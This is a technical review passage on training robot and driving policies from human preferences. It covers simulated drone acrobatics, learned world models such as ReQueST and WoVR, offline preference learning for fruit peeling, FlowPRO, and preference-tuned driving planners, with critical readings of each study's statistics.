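### Where demonstrations are enough, and where there are none

Demonstrations are the cheaper and safer source of training data when a competent person can already do the task through the machine's own controls and the machine does not need to do it better. Driving a car along an ordinary road nearly fits this description, since the controls were built for people and every trip can produce a recording. A slow table-top task also suits demonstrations if a few hundred recordings cover the usual situations and a failed test only requires another attempt.

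The advantage of demonstrations shrinks if the policy needs many rounds of correction, or if the operator's speed and errors are unacceptable in the finished product. Even then, one rough demonstration may help, as in DemPref, because the learner avoids some of its worst early behaviour and people have fewer questions to answer.

For some tasks there are no demonstrations to record. The exoskeletons for people with paralysed legs are one example, and no person could easily have steered the simulated hopper through a backflip. Nor can anyone demonstrate a movement that has to be faster than human reactions allow. In these cases, the behaviour to judge has to come from another source.

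## Simulators, hand-built and learned

If people judge simulated clips and the policy practises in the same simulator, the real machine does not have to move until training is over. Premise 6 of the argument for demonstrations includes this point, along with the claim that simulation only partly removes the burdens. How much it removes depends on how well the simulator predicts the results of the machine's actions.

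### Acrobatics learned from simulated clips

Acrobatic drones are poorly suited to learning by trial because almost every early attempt ends in a crash. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues avoided these crashes by collecting every comparison in a hand-built simulator. They wanted a policy that flies a powerloop, a continuous vertical loop. The policy receives the drone's position, velocity, orientation and rotation, and outputs the total thrust and the rates of rotation about three axes.

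One person watched 1,064 pairs of 1.25-second clips and answered "I can't tell" for 64 of them, which left 1,000 usable comparisons. A fifth of these were collected at the start and the rest in later rounds, as the policy changed. The clips total 44 minutes. The policy trained for 30 million steps, which is 167 hours of flight at the 50 commands a second that the real drone later received. If a battery lasted five minutes, a real drone would have needed 2,000 charged batteries to fly that long. In the simulator, the whole procedure took 4 hours and 43 minutes, including the labelling.

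The team fitted five reward models to the same answers instead of one. Each gives a score to every moment of a clip, so the clip's total has a mean, m, and a standard deviation, s, which is large when the five models disagree. A new formula replaces Bradley-Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Suppose the mean scores of two loops are 4 and 3. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the formula predicts that a person will choose the first loop with probability 92%. If both are 2, it predicts only 64%. The Bradley-Terry formula gives 73% in either case, because it does not account for the models' uncertainty.

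The models' disagreement also steers exploration. During policy training, each score includes a random bonus that averages 0.8 times the models' standard deviation, so the policy tends to try whatever the models disagree about. Before the first comparisons, the policy earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Both methods would be dangerous on a real drone, which could fly into the floor while exploring, but in a simulator they use only computing time.

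Merk and colleagues tested the method by having a script answer the questions according to a hand-written score for powerloops. The resulting policies scored 88.4% as high as policies trained directly on the hand-written score, compared with 55.2% for an older preference method. Each figure averages three runs, and the runs varied so much that the difference between the two preference methods is only about 1.4 times its standard error. In an earlier version of the paper, *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences* (2025), the team says that many policies never got beyond the first half-flip and that the variation kept it from consistently showing statistical significance.

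The transfer to a real machine is more impressive. Policies trained with the hand-written score, with the script's answers and with the person's answers all flew continuous loops on a 220-gram drone without further training. Another policy flew a vertical figure of eight, for which nobody had written a score. The team gives no success rate over repeated flights, so it is unclear how reliable these policies are.

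### What the hand-written score got wrong

Engineers who can let a policy practise in a simulator may still need human comparisons, because a score they write by hand can fail to match what people prefer. Merk and colleagues' hand-written score rewarded movement along a circle and penalised jittery commands and movement out of the loop's plane. It agreed with the person on only 60.7% of the pairs in which the person had a preference, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

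The team attributes the low agreement to the score rather than to careless answers. Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain it, because if the score had matched the person's taste exactly, the person would have had to guess on nearly 80% of the pairs to bring agreement down to 60.7%. But the method deliberately selects some pairs on which the reward models disagree, and many of those may be close calls. The study also had only one annotator, and another person might have agreed with the score more often or disagreed with the first annotator. The figure is good evidence that this score missed something this person cared about, but weaker evidence about hand-written scores in general.

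The policy trained on the score also flew real loops, so the score still had some use despite the low agreement. Comparisons matter more for the style of a manoeuvre, and for new manoeuvres like the figure of eight, than for getting the drone to complete a loop.

### The gap between simulation and reality

Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, defines the sim-to-real gap as the mismatch between simulated and real transitions:

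next situation in the simulator = f_sim(situation, action, e)

next situation in reality = f_real(situation, action)

Here e stands for the simulator's settings, such as the masses of objects. Suppose the simulated drone's motors are 2% stronger than the real ones. A command that makes the simulated drone hover lets the real one sink 15 centimetres in 1.25 seconds and almost two and a half metres in five. A policy that repeats a fixed list of commands would hit the ground. One that receives the drone's height 50 times a second can add thrust as soon as the drone starts to sink. Engineers often make policies more tolerant of such errors by varying e between simulated runs, so that the policy has to cope with both weak and strong motors.

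Drone flight is well suited to simulation because the drone touches only air, and a few equations describe how a rigid body moves under the thrust of four rotors. Even so, Merk and colleagues' simulator combined a standard thrust formula with corrections fitted to data.

Contact is hard to simulate. If the simulator's friction is slightly too high, a simulated gripper holds a sleeve that the real gripper drops, and the two runs have little in common after that. A knife changes the shape of what it touches, so a simulator of cutting also has to predict where the material gives way. Cloth can deform in so many ways that simulating it accurately is slow. For a robot in a crowd, what happens next depends on what people decide to do, including how they react to the robot, and the laws of physics don't predict those decisions. Other road users are hard to simulate for the same reason, which makes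 logged scenes attractive to engineers tuning driving planners.

Comparisons add another problem, because people judge only what the simulator draws. Merk and colleagues note that an annotator can see the shape and smoothness of a flight but not the thrust commands, the exact rotation rates or the energy used. Suppose two simulated loops look nearly the same, but the slightly rounder one requires thrust commands that jump between minimum and maximum 25 times a second. People will choose the rounder loop, but a real drone may not be able to fly it, because real motors take time to change speed. The choice is sensible given what people can see, so a thousand more comparisons from the same simulator would not reveal the mistake. Engineers can prevent it by keeping a hand-written penalty for jittery commands alongside the learned score, or by flying the drone occasionally during training.

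The camera angle matters too, because a loop that looks round from one side can look flattened from another. The 2025 version of the paper notes that placing the camera already requires some idea of what the finished manoeuvre should look like.

### The case for practising in simulation

Some researchers think simulated practice will become the normal way to finish training a robot. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, bases this prediction on the history of language models. Developers first trained those models to imitate huge amounts of text, which made them fluent but confidently wrong. According to Vedder, the models became much more reliable when developers added reinforcement learning, which scores whole attempts at a problem by their outcome. Most of the computing for training now goes into this second stage.

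Robots trained by imitation have a similar reliability problem, and Vedder thinks having people correct the policy by hand for every new task, as in DAgger, is untenable. Robot developers also lack a store of recordings comparable to the text on the internet. Vedder therefore expects the most successful approach to be large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in traditional simulators that engineers have matched to real scenes.

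The analogy is weakest at the step from simulator to reality, because a robot that folds simulated shirts is practising an imitation of its task, while a language model that practises on mathematics problems is already doing the real one. A proof that is correct in training is also correct in use. The prediction therefore depends on whether engineers can cheaply build, for each new task, a simulator that models contact with objects well enough.

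Training in simulation has had mixed results so far. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, reports that the company Figure trained a humanoid to walk in simulation and transferred the policy to a real robot without changes, but adds that the strategy works less well for many other tasks. A dissertation on simulation pipelines, *From Simulation to Reality*, reports transfers across six robot platforms within weeks. It also reports that some skills needed human guidance beyond a well-designed score. For example, two robot hands learned to play the piano from sheet music only when given experts' fingering annotations.

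Much of the remaining cost is engineering time. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) credits large-scale parallel simulation with major progress but calls current approaches brittle and task-specific. Engineers have to design scores, sequences of practice tasks and demonstrations for every skill. Human comparisons can replace the hand-designed scores, as the figure of eight shows, but somebody still has to build the scene.

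Companies are trying to automate that work as well. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that turns one physical task into many reusable simulated worlds. The company had acquired the system's developer a week earlier, so its account is partly promotional. In *From Generalists to Specialists*, Zhang and Anwar argue instead for reinforcement learning on real robots, partly because substitutes such as human videos and simulated data rarely provide enough detail for manipulation.

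Premise 6 understates what simulation can do for flying and walking. Engineers can already move nearly all the judging and practice into simulation, leaving mainly the final tests for the real machine. The premise is still about right for handling shirts.

### Asking about behaviour that never happened

When nobody can write down the physics, engineers can use a learned simulator instead. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, which uses a learned simulator to find out what people want before the machine acts on it.

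First, the engineers record behaviour from any source and fit a learned simulator to it. A program then generates hypothetical trajectories in the simulator, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The engineers fit several reward models to these labels, and the program uses the models to generate new trajectories. Once the person is satisfied with the reward models, the machine starts to act in the real environment, using the simulator and the reward models to plan its movements.

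The program does not compose trajectories at random. It searches for the trajectory that maximises:

J(trajectory) + λ × ln P(trajectory)

P is the probability that the learned simulator assigns to the trajectory, and J measures how useful a label on it would be. ReQueST uses four versions of J in turn. The first favours trajectories on which the reward models' predictions differ, and the second favours those unlike anything the person has labelled. The third favours trajectories with the highest predicted score, to expose behaviour that the models overrate. The fourth favours those with the lowest predicted score, which supplies examples of accidents. λ sets the balance between realism and usefulness. With λ at zero, the program may propose physically impossible trajectories, while a very large λ restricts it to those to which the simulator assigns a high probability.

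The search for the highest score addresses the failure described earlier, in which a reward model learned from slow sleeve movements that faster is always better. ReQueST would show people a sleeve moving at 40 centimetres a second without waiting for the policy to reach that speed. In a car-racing game, performance fell furthest when Reddy and colleagues left out the search for the lowest score, because without it the examples seldom showed the car leaving the road.

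In a simple navigation task, a point had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap during training and close to it in the final test. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without visiting any, and the point never entered the trap afterwards. Methods that used feedback only on real trajectories never learned about the trap and failed in 75% of test runs.

This result is weaker than it sounds. A script gave all the labels in these experiments. For the navigation task, Reddy and colleagues wrote the simulator by hand, and each question could place the point anywhere on the map. When the starting position stayed the same, ReQueST did no better than the methods that used real trajectories. In the car-racing game, they learned the simulator from random driving, which may itself leave the road. They suggest using safe demonstrations instead, or spreading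 the harm of the initial exploration over many later tasks that reuse the same simulator.

### ReQueST with real people in a 3D world

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested whether the method still works when people supply both the recordings and the feedback. The "real" environment was a computer-generated arena seen from the learner's viewpoint, with no physical robot. The learner had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when it stepped on a button. In one version, it could fall off the edge of the arena.

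Twenty contractors each spent eight hours, or 160 person-hours in total, moving around the arena with a keyboard. The team asked them to explore as widely as possible without falling, not just collect apples. This produced about 15,000 recordings of up to 15 seconds each. The team then trained a network on the recordings to predict future images from past images and a sequence of actions. They penalised errors up to 150 steps ahead to keep the predictions from degrading after the first few steps.

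The feedback took only ten more person-hours. One contractor watched short predicted videos and drew a curve under each to show how well the learner was doing at every moment, giving the lowest value whenever it came close to the edge. The first 500 videos showed the predicted results of random actions. For the other 200, the team searched for action sequences that the reward model scored very high or very low.

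After this training, the learner collected two of the three apples on average. A learner acting at random collected one and fell off the edge in about half of its runs. A learner trained by standard reinforcement learning on the true score collected all three apples but fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on the platform. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, and the contractors caused all of them while exploring. More careful contractors could have brought the number close to zero.

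A second experiment gave the most encouraging result for physical machines. Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole procedure with new feedback. The learner was about as safe as before. It did not need examples of falling because the recordings still contained many positions near the edge, which the contractor had marked as bad.

That only works if there is some warning before a situation becomes unsafe. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The situation goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly when the gripper opens. Engineers might record a robot dropping plastic cups and hope that the simulator generalises to porcelain.

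Other details make the method look further from a real robot:

- The learned simulator was too inaccurate to serve as a safety test. Apples shimmered in and out of view, and long predictions sometimes dissolved into a jumble of colours.
- The team chose the reward model's settings by trying the resulting learners in the "real" arena, which it acknowledges would not be an option with a physical machine.
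- Planning was slow. Before each burst of movement, the learner simulated 128 possible futures and picked the best, so a 15-second run took about 15 minutes on 50 computers. A robot would have to plan 60 times faster.
- The score was not purely human. A hand-written bonus for eating an apple applied when the predicted score rose and then suddenly dropped. The learner sometimes triggered it by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

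### From sketches to comparisons

Drawing a curve gives much more information than choosing between two clips, so the figure of ten hours of feedback may not apply to comparisons. When Rahtz and colleagues replaced the curves with the labels good, unsafe and neutral, the learner barely managed to eat one apple. Only about ten of the first 500 videos showed an apple being eaten, which left the reward model with very little to learn from. Comparisons would have the same problem, since a person can't prefer the clip where an apple is eaten if neither clip shows that.

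Reddy and colleagues mentioned comparisons as a possible form of feedback but did not test them. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) tested them in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, which introduced a method called MoP-RL. A learner that plans with a learned simulator already generates many possible futures when deciding what to do, and MoP-RL picks varied pairs of these for people to compare. It needed far fewer interactions with the environment than preference methods without a learned simulator. The idea therefore doesn't depend on sketched scores or a hand-built simulator, though it still needs a source of recordings.

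### World models for robot arms

The learned simulators of 2026 are much better than the one that lost track of apples. For the WoVR system, Jiang and colleagues adapted a video generator with about five billion parameters to predict camera images from a sequence of robot actions. A VLA chooses actions based on the predicted images, the generator predicts what happens next, and an on-policy algorithm improves the VLA using these simulated rollouts.

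In simulated benchmark tasks, training a policy directly on 2,500 rollouts per group of ten tasks raised its average success rate from 40.5% to only 44.6%. When Jiang and colleagues instead used the same number of rollouts to train the video model and let the policy practise inside it, the success rate reached 69.5%. A policy that had started with many more demonstrations improved from 88.1% to 96.0% with the video model, and to 89.7% with direct training.

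The main danger is that the video model shows a success that would not happen, such as the gripper lifting a banana when the real gripper would close beside it. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the actions that led to the imaginary success. Small errors also grow because the model builds each prediction on its own earlier output. If it predicts eight images at a time and each prediction has a 1% chance of going seriously wrong, the chance of making 64 predictions without a serious error is only 53%.

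WoVR limits these errors in three ways. First, every prediction uses the run's opening image as well as the most recent images, which keeps the scene from drifting. The team also added slight noise to the recent images during training so that the model would predict more accurately from its own imperfect output. In a test of video quality, scenes drifted and objects disappeared when the team left out either the opening image or the noise.

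The second measure is to start some imagined rollouts from real images recorded shortly before the points where the current policy tends to fail. In the example above, if the decisive moment is ten predictions away instead of 64, the chance of reaching it without a serious error rises from 53% to 90%.

The third is to update the video model after the policy has changed. WoVR spends 1,500 of its rollouts on the original policy and the other 1,000 on the improved one. Before the update, success in the imagined rollouts could keep rising while success in the test environment lagged behind. On two of the task groups, Jiang and colleagues measured how much the policy's success depends on this update and on starting some imagined runs close to the likely failure:

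| Training of the video model | Average success |
|---|---|
| 1,500 rollouts of the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 rollouts of the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 of the original policy and 1,000 of the improved one | 82.5% |
| The same mixture, with every imagined run starting from the beginning | 79.7% |

An extra 1,000 rollouts of the original policy added less than two percentage points, while 1,000 rollouts of the improved policy added almost seven. Like a reward model, a learned simulator therefore becomes outdated as the policy changes, and fresh learner rollouts help with both.

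The improvement carried over to real arms. On a Franka arm, the average success rate over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, with 30 trials per task. On the less precise AgileX Piper, it rose from 15.5% to 28.9%. Towel folding, one of the Piper's tasks, went from three successes to six (10% to 20%), which could easily be chance. With a stronger VLA, the rate went from 20% to 30%. Cloth remains difficult for learned simulators too, at least with this amount of data and this arm.

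WoVR's score comes from a network trained on labelled images to recognise whether the task has succeeded, not from human comparisons. Engineers could replace this network with a reward model fitted to comparisons of imagined clips, but the results do not show how well that would work. A person judging how gently the arm put a banana on a plate needs the video model to get the whole movement right, whereas a success detector only has to recognise the banana on the plate.

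### The recordings carry the cost

A learned simulator can reduce the rollouts needed for both judging and policy training, but it needs recorded behaviour to learn from. ReQueST takes its recordings from people, who can try to stay safe, while WoVR takes them from the policy itself, including its failures. A video model trained only on successful grasps would have little basis for predicting a failed one.

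The safest recordings may therefore produce a misleading simulator. Suppose all the recordings of the shirt-folding arm show slow movements. A simulator trained on them may predict that a sleeve moving at 40 centimetres a second also lands neatly, because none of the recordings show cloth whipping round. ReQueST would show the simulated clip to a person, who would see a quick, tidy fold and approve of it. That approval would support the reward model's error instead of correcting it.

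Hand-built simulators have an advantage over learned ones when demonstrations are scarce. Merk and colleagues did not need recordings of a pilot flying a loop, because the equations of flight apply even to a loop that nobody has flown. Rahtz and colleagues expect that learning a simulator for helicopter aerobatics would require demonstrations of the manoeuvres themselves, which only a few experts could provide.

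Wide coverage is also expensive. At the rates assumed earlier, 160 hours of exploration with a small robot arm would cost about $3,500, and ten hours of feedback another $200. The total is almost four times the $962 for 4,000 on-policy rollouts, and far more than the $110 for 400 rollouts with a replay buffer. Reusing the simulator for ten tasks would lower the cost to about $550 per task. These figures are rough because Rahtz and colleagues do not know how much data a real task such as loading a dishwasher would need.

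A learned simulator is easier to justify when accidents are expensive. If one learner rollout in 1,000 causes $10,000 of damage, accidents add an expected $10 to the cost of each rollout, and the 400 rollouts cost about $4,100 instead of $110. The simulator is then cheaper even for a single task, as long as the people making the recordings can explore widely without having the same accidents.

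## Comparing recordings and plans instead of new behaviour

People can judge recordings without a simulator and without the learner having to act, because the behaviour has already happened, usually under an operator's control. If the machine plans its movements in advance, people can also judge the plans before it carries them out, if it ever does.

### Learning a score from recordings

In offline preference learning, people compare clips from a fixed collection of recordings. A reward model fitted to their answers then scores every moment in the collection, including the many that nobody judged. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the scored recordings.

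The main risk is that the policy chooses an action that is missing from the recordings and that the reward model overrates, since no rollout will expose the mistake before the test. Offline algorithms therefore tend to be pessimistic, assigning a low value wherever the recordings leave the value uncertain. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a performance guarantee for a pessimistic algorithm that learns from comparisons of whole trajectories. This algorithm differs from the version that learns from numerical scores only in how it fits the reward model.

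Much of the experimental evidence comes from simulated tasks in which a script replaces the human judge. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) uses such a script and adds human answers for its manipulation tasks. Tests on real robots are rarer and smaller. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an operator used a keyboard to record 50 attempts at lifting a banana and 50 at opening a drawer, of which about half succeeded. A person compared only five pairs of clips for the banana and ten for the drawer. A program then used a pretrained video network to find clips that looked similar and copied the person's answers to thousands of other pairs.

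The resulting policy lifted the banana in eight of ten runs and opened the drawer in seven of ten. Behaviour cloning lifted the banana in two runs and opened the drawer in four. The difference for the banana is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference for the drawer could easily be. When the team fitted the reward model to the human answers alone, the policy succeeded in five of ten runs on each task, and the model gave high scores to part of a failed lift. Comparisons are useful here because half of the recordings are failures, and behaviour cloning imitates them along with the successes.

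A comparison of two whole clips doesn't show which moment made the difference. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use expert demonstrations to estimate which moments mattered. For each step of a judged clip, their program finds the most similar moments in the demonstrations and gives the step a weight based on how similar they are.

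### Weighted imitation

A simpler way to use judgments of recordings is weighted imitation, in which good moments count more than bad ones, as in the T-shirt experiment. A common choice of weight for a moment with score r is:

weight = exp(β × r) / (average of exp(β × r) over the recordings)

β is a number that the engineers choose. At zero, every moment counts equally, as in plain cloning.

Suppose two recordings show nearly the same view of a potato, but the operator cut 1 millimetre deep in one and 3 millimetres deep in the other. Plain cloning with squared error gives a depth of 2 millimetres. If the shallow cut scores 1, the deep cut scores 0 and β is 2, the shallow cut counts exp(2) = 7.39 times as much. The policy then cuts (7.39 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 8.39 = 1.24 millimetres deep. A larger β brings the depth closer to 1 millimetre, but no choice of weights gives a half-millimetre cut.

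Weighted imitation largely avoids the problem of overrated, untried actions because it only selects among actions that operators took. For the same reason, it can't learn a better technique than the best one in the recordings.

### Peeling with a knife

In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) used weighted imitation for a task where free exploration would be a bad idea. They mounted a knife on a seven-jointed arm, and an operator peeled fruit and vegetables by remote control, one stroke per recording. The final policies learned from 50 recorded strokes on cucumbers, 150 on apples and 200 on potatoes. Each potato provided about six strokes, so the 200 recordings used about 33 potatoes.

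The team tested several ways of controlling the robot arm on cucumbers, with ten strokes each. A desktop controller worked every time and took 46 seconds per stroke, while virtual-reality controllers worked only twice. Guiding the arm by hand also worked every time and took 14 seconds per stroke, but the robot failed whenever it replayed those movements. The recordings did not capture how far the arm had yielded to the pressure of the knife while a person was holding it.

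One expert then scored the recordings. These labels were not pairwise comparisons. Each stroke received an overall grade from 0 to 9, and each half-second of it received one of six thickness labels, such as "nominal" or "excessive". A 46-second stroke therefore needs about 90 thickness labels. A table converts each label to a number between 0 and 1, and for apples the score of a moment is usually:

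score = 0.85 × thickness value + 0.15 × overall value

A moment when the peel is slightly thick (0.8) scores 0.83 in an excellent stroke (1.0) and 0.755 in a mediocre one (0.5). A moment when the peel is excessively thick scores zero whatever the stroke's overall grade.

Lin and colleagues fitted a reward model to these scores. On held-out recordings, it ranked pairs in the same order as the expert more than 90% of the time. They then froze the cloned policy and, without having the robot cut anything, trained a small second network to add a correction to each of the policy's actions. If the cloned policy would cut 2 millimetres deep where a high-scoring recording shows 1 millimetre, training pushes the correction towards −1 millimetre. A penalty on large corrections keeps the arm close to what it already does well.

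The finished policies succeeded in all ten trials on each of the three familiar kinds of produce, where success means a grade above 3. A perfect score in ten trials is compatible with a true success rate of 72%. On unfamiliar produce, the cucumber policy succeeded on five of ten zucchini, the apple policy on nine of ten pears and the potato policy on eight of ten daikon radishes.

To measure the effect of the correction, the team ran five trials of each version of the policy:

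| Version | Apple: successes | Apple: mean grade | Potato: successes | Potato: mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 3 of 5 | 3.8 | 4 of 5 | 5.9 |
| Correction, both kinds of score | 5 of 5 | 7.1 | 5 of 5 | 7.3 |
| Correction, thickness only | 2 of 5 | 3.8 | 3 of 5 | 4.0 |
| Correction, overall grade only | 0 of 5 | 1.4 | 3 of 5 | 4.4 |
| Offline reinforcement learning, same reward model | 0 of 5 | 0.2 | 0 of 5 | 2.6 |

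Lin and colleagues report an improvement of "up to 40%", which appears to be the rise in the success rate on apples from 60% to 100%. With only five trials per policy, the 95% confidence intervals overlap (23–88% and 57–100%). If the two policies were equally good, there would still be a 22% chance that both failures came from the cloned policy. The grades are somewhat better evidence, since the mean grade on apples almost doubled.

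The results do not show that pairwise comparisons would have worked as well. Comparing two whole strokes gives roughly the same kind of information as the overall grades, and the apple policy did worse than plain cloning with those grades alone. The detailed thickness labels seem to have been necessary, at least for apples, whose thin, slippery skin leaves little room for error.

The learner also had to cut real produce in the tests. The team compared twelve versions of the policy, running each five times on apples and five times on potatoes, for a total of 120 trials. As with any method that depends on coverage, the policies failed when conditions differed too much from the recordings. For example, the cucumber policy could not peel apples, and the apple policy could not peel potatoes.

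### When the robot supplies the bad example

Researchers sometimes describe a method as offline even though the learner produces part of the data. *FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains vision-language-action models on pairs of preferred and rejected behaviour, and the rejected behaviour comes from the robot's own mistakes.

An operator watches the current policy control a two-armed robot. When the operator sees it make an error or do something dangerous, the robot rewinds to a point just before the error began. The segment the robot had just executed becomes the rejected behaviour. A headset shows the operator the camera image from that earlier point so they can put the objects back where they were. The operator then performs the same part of the task by remote control, and this recording becomes the preferred behaviour. The operator does not need to compare two clips, because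 taking over already implies a preference.

A robot therefore has to make a mistake to supply the rejected half of each pair, though the operator can stop it early, for instance when a USB plug touches the rim of its socket. The method counts as offline only because each round of training uses a fixed batch of data. Wu and colleagues repeated the procedure for three rounds and collected 90 to 161 pairs per task, in addition to the 298 to 773 demonstrations they had used to train the initial policy.

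FlowPRO builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the following probability as high as possible for each pair:

P(preferred beats rejected) = σ(β × [ln(π(a⁺) / π₀(a⁺)) − ln(π(a⁻) / π₀(a⁻))])

a⁺ is the preferred action and a⁻ the rejected one. π is the policy in training, π₀ is a frozen reference policy, and σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred action and halves that of the rejected one, the formula gives 80%. It also gives 80% if the preferred action becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. In that case, the policy has shifted towards other actions that nobody has judged.

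This happened on the real robot, where plain DPO succeeded only 13% of the time after one round when packing two cosmetics containers. Wu and colleagues added a term that makes the policy copy the preferred action and another that keeps the probabilities of the preferred and rejected actions close to the reference policy's. These additions raised the success rate to 94%. Copying the corrections without contrasting good and bad actions reached 90%. The gap was wider when the containers started in unfamiliar positions, with 91% for the modified DPO and 75% for copying alone.

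After three rounds, FlowPRO succeeded on 92–99% of attempts across four tasks and two VLAs. A version of DAgger that learned only from the operator's corrections, with the same mix of old and new data, reached 85–93%, so the rejected segments seem to add 4 to 9 percentage points. These figures are unusually precise for robotics because each comes from 300 runs. Comparing five methods took 12,000 runs, or about 110 hours of robot movement, so testing required far more rollouts than collecting the pairs did.

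Some of the preferred behaviour in FlowPRO is drawn by a program and never tried on the robot. For moments in a rejected segment, the program draws a smooth path from the robot's mistaken position back to the operator's correction. Wu and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the drawn part of the path typically spans only a few millimetres to a centimetre. They also draw no paths from the last second of a rejected segment, when the robot is most likely to be touching something.

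### Ranking paths that nobody drives

Driving planners make it easier to judge plans without carrying them out. Given the camera images and laser scans from a recorded scene, a planner outputs a path, typically eight positions over the next four seconds. It can generate a thousand paths for the same scene, and a person or a program can rank them.

In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) used this approach, in a method called TrajHF, to try to make a planner drive more aggressively, for example by overtaking a slow cyclist instead of following. The team, which included researchers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, first needed to find scenes in which driving style matters. Labelling scenes by hand was inefficient, so they took moments when a human driver had taken over from the car and sorted them into classes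 such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative". These classes helped them define rules and train models to find similar scenes, and people spot-checked the results. The final dataset contained 4,489 clips of aggressive driving.

In training, Li and colleagues score each proposed path by how close it is to the one the human driver took, although they describe their method in terms of human rankings. Half of the score depends on the average distance between the two paths and half on the distance between their end points. The planner proposes eight paths for each scene, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. For example, if three paths score −1, −2 and −3, the average is −2 and the standard deviation is 0.82, so the best path gets a weight of 1.22, the middle one 0 and the worst −1.22. A cloning term helps preserve the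 planner's normal driving ability.

People compared paths only in the evaluation. Five annotators looked at pairs of paths for 199 scenes, without knowing which planner had produced which. They judged that the TrajHF path matched the desired style at least as well as the original planner's 75% of the time, compared with 65% for a planner trained by ordinary imitation on the same clips. These percentages include ties, so they don't show how often annotators preferred the new path. The team had also picked scenes in which the original planner departed furthest from the desired style. Still, the evaluation shows that people can compare plans on logged scenes, and a developer could use such comparisons for training too.

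Li and colleagues report no tests in which other traffic reacted to the car. They report a score of 94.0 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded scenes in which other road users don't respond to the planned path, but that result seems to concern the planner's design rather than the change in style.

*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used preferences to make a planner safer, because imitation learning can penalise safe and unsafe paths equally. For example, if a human driver stops 2 metres behind a truck, a path that stops 2 metres earlier has the same squared error as one that continues 2 metres further and touches the truck.

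The preferences in DriveDPO come from rules and a recorded human path, not from people ranking plans. The NAVSIM simulator computes the following score for each path:

score = no at-fault collision × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

A path with a progress value of 0.8 and full marks for everything else scores 0.92. A path that leaves the road scores zero, however much progress it makes.

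The planner chooses among 8,192 fixed paths. Shang and colleagues first train it to favour paths that have a high safety score and are close to the human driver's. They then draw 1,024 paths from the planner for each scene. The one with the best combination of safety and closeness becomes the preferred path. They choose the unsafe path closest to the human's as the rejected one, because imitation learning tends to overlook this kind of mistake. A DPO update then raises the probability of the preferred path relative to the rejected one.

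This second stage raised the NAVSIM score from 88.8 to 90.0, while human drivers score 94.8. Using the lowest-scoring path as the rejected one raised the score only to 89.3, so the choice of rejected path accounts for more than half of the gain.

Shang and colleagues also tested the planner in closed loop, where the car follows its own plans and the simulated world responds. It completed 30.6% of the 220 short routes in the Bench2Drive benchmark within the time limit and without a traffic violation. The best competing planner in the comparison completed 30.0%, one or two routes fewer. There is no closed-loop result for the planner without the DPO stage, so it is unclear whether the preferences helped. The two benchmarks use different data and measures, but a score of 90 points on recorded scenes evidently does not guarantee that a planner can drive a whole route.

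### Judging the plan just before it happens

In Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), Cai and colleagues also have people judge plans, but the learner is driving a simulated car while they do so. A line of dots, updated once a second, shows where the car will go over the next ten steps if it keeps repeating its current action. If the dots lead into another vehicle, the human supervisor takes over for those ten steps.

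The takeover then supplies several preferences. If the car is about to drift into a parked truck and the supervisor steers left, PPL records that steering left is better than the learner's action at the current position. It records the same preference for the next few predicted positions, each closer to the truck, although the car never reaches them. The policy learns from these preferences and by cloning the supervisor's actions. Corrections alone would cover only the positions where the supervisor was driving, which are safer because the supervisor took over early.

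With real human supervisors, the trained policy completed 76% of test drives after 10,000 training steps, and the supervisors controlled 2,900 of those steps. The experiment took 12 minutes. The best competing method completed 46% and needed 4,900 human steps, while behaviour cloning on 20,000 human steps completed none. The human drivers completed 95%.

Further tests used a trained policy in place of the supervisor. PPL succeeded 81% of the time with the predicted preferences and 42% of the time with cloning alone. It succeeded only 36% of the time when the learner copied the supervisor's action in the predicted positions without contrasting that action with its own.

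Extending a correction to predicted positions assumes that the correction would still be right at those positions, which becomes less likely the further ahead the prediction goes. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the learner can be than the person, under certain assumptions. One part of the bound depends on how different the situations covered by the preferences are from those the learner visits. Another part grows with the square root of the errors in the preferences and in the fitting, so making these errors 100 times smaller reduces that part only tenfold. Predicting further ahead covers more of the situations the learner will face but makes the preferences less accurate. In the driving task, predicting four steps ahead worked best.

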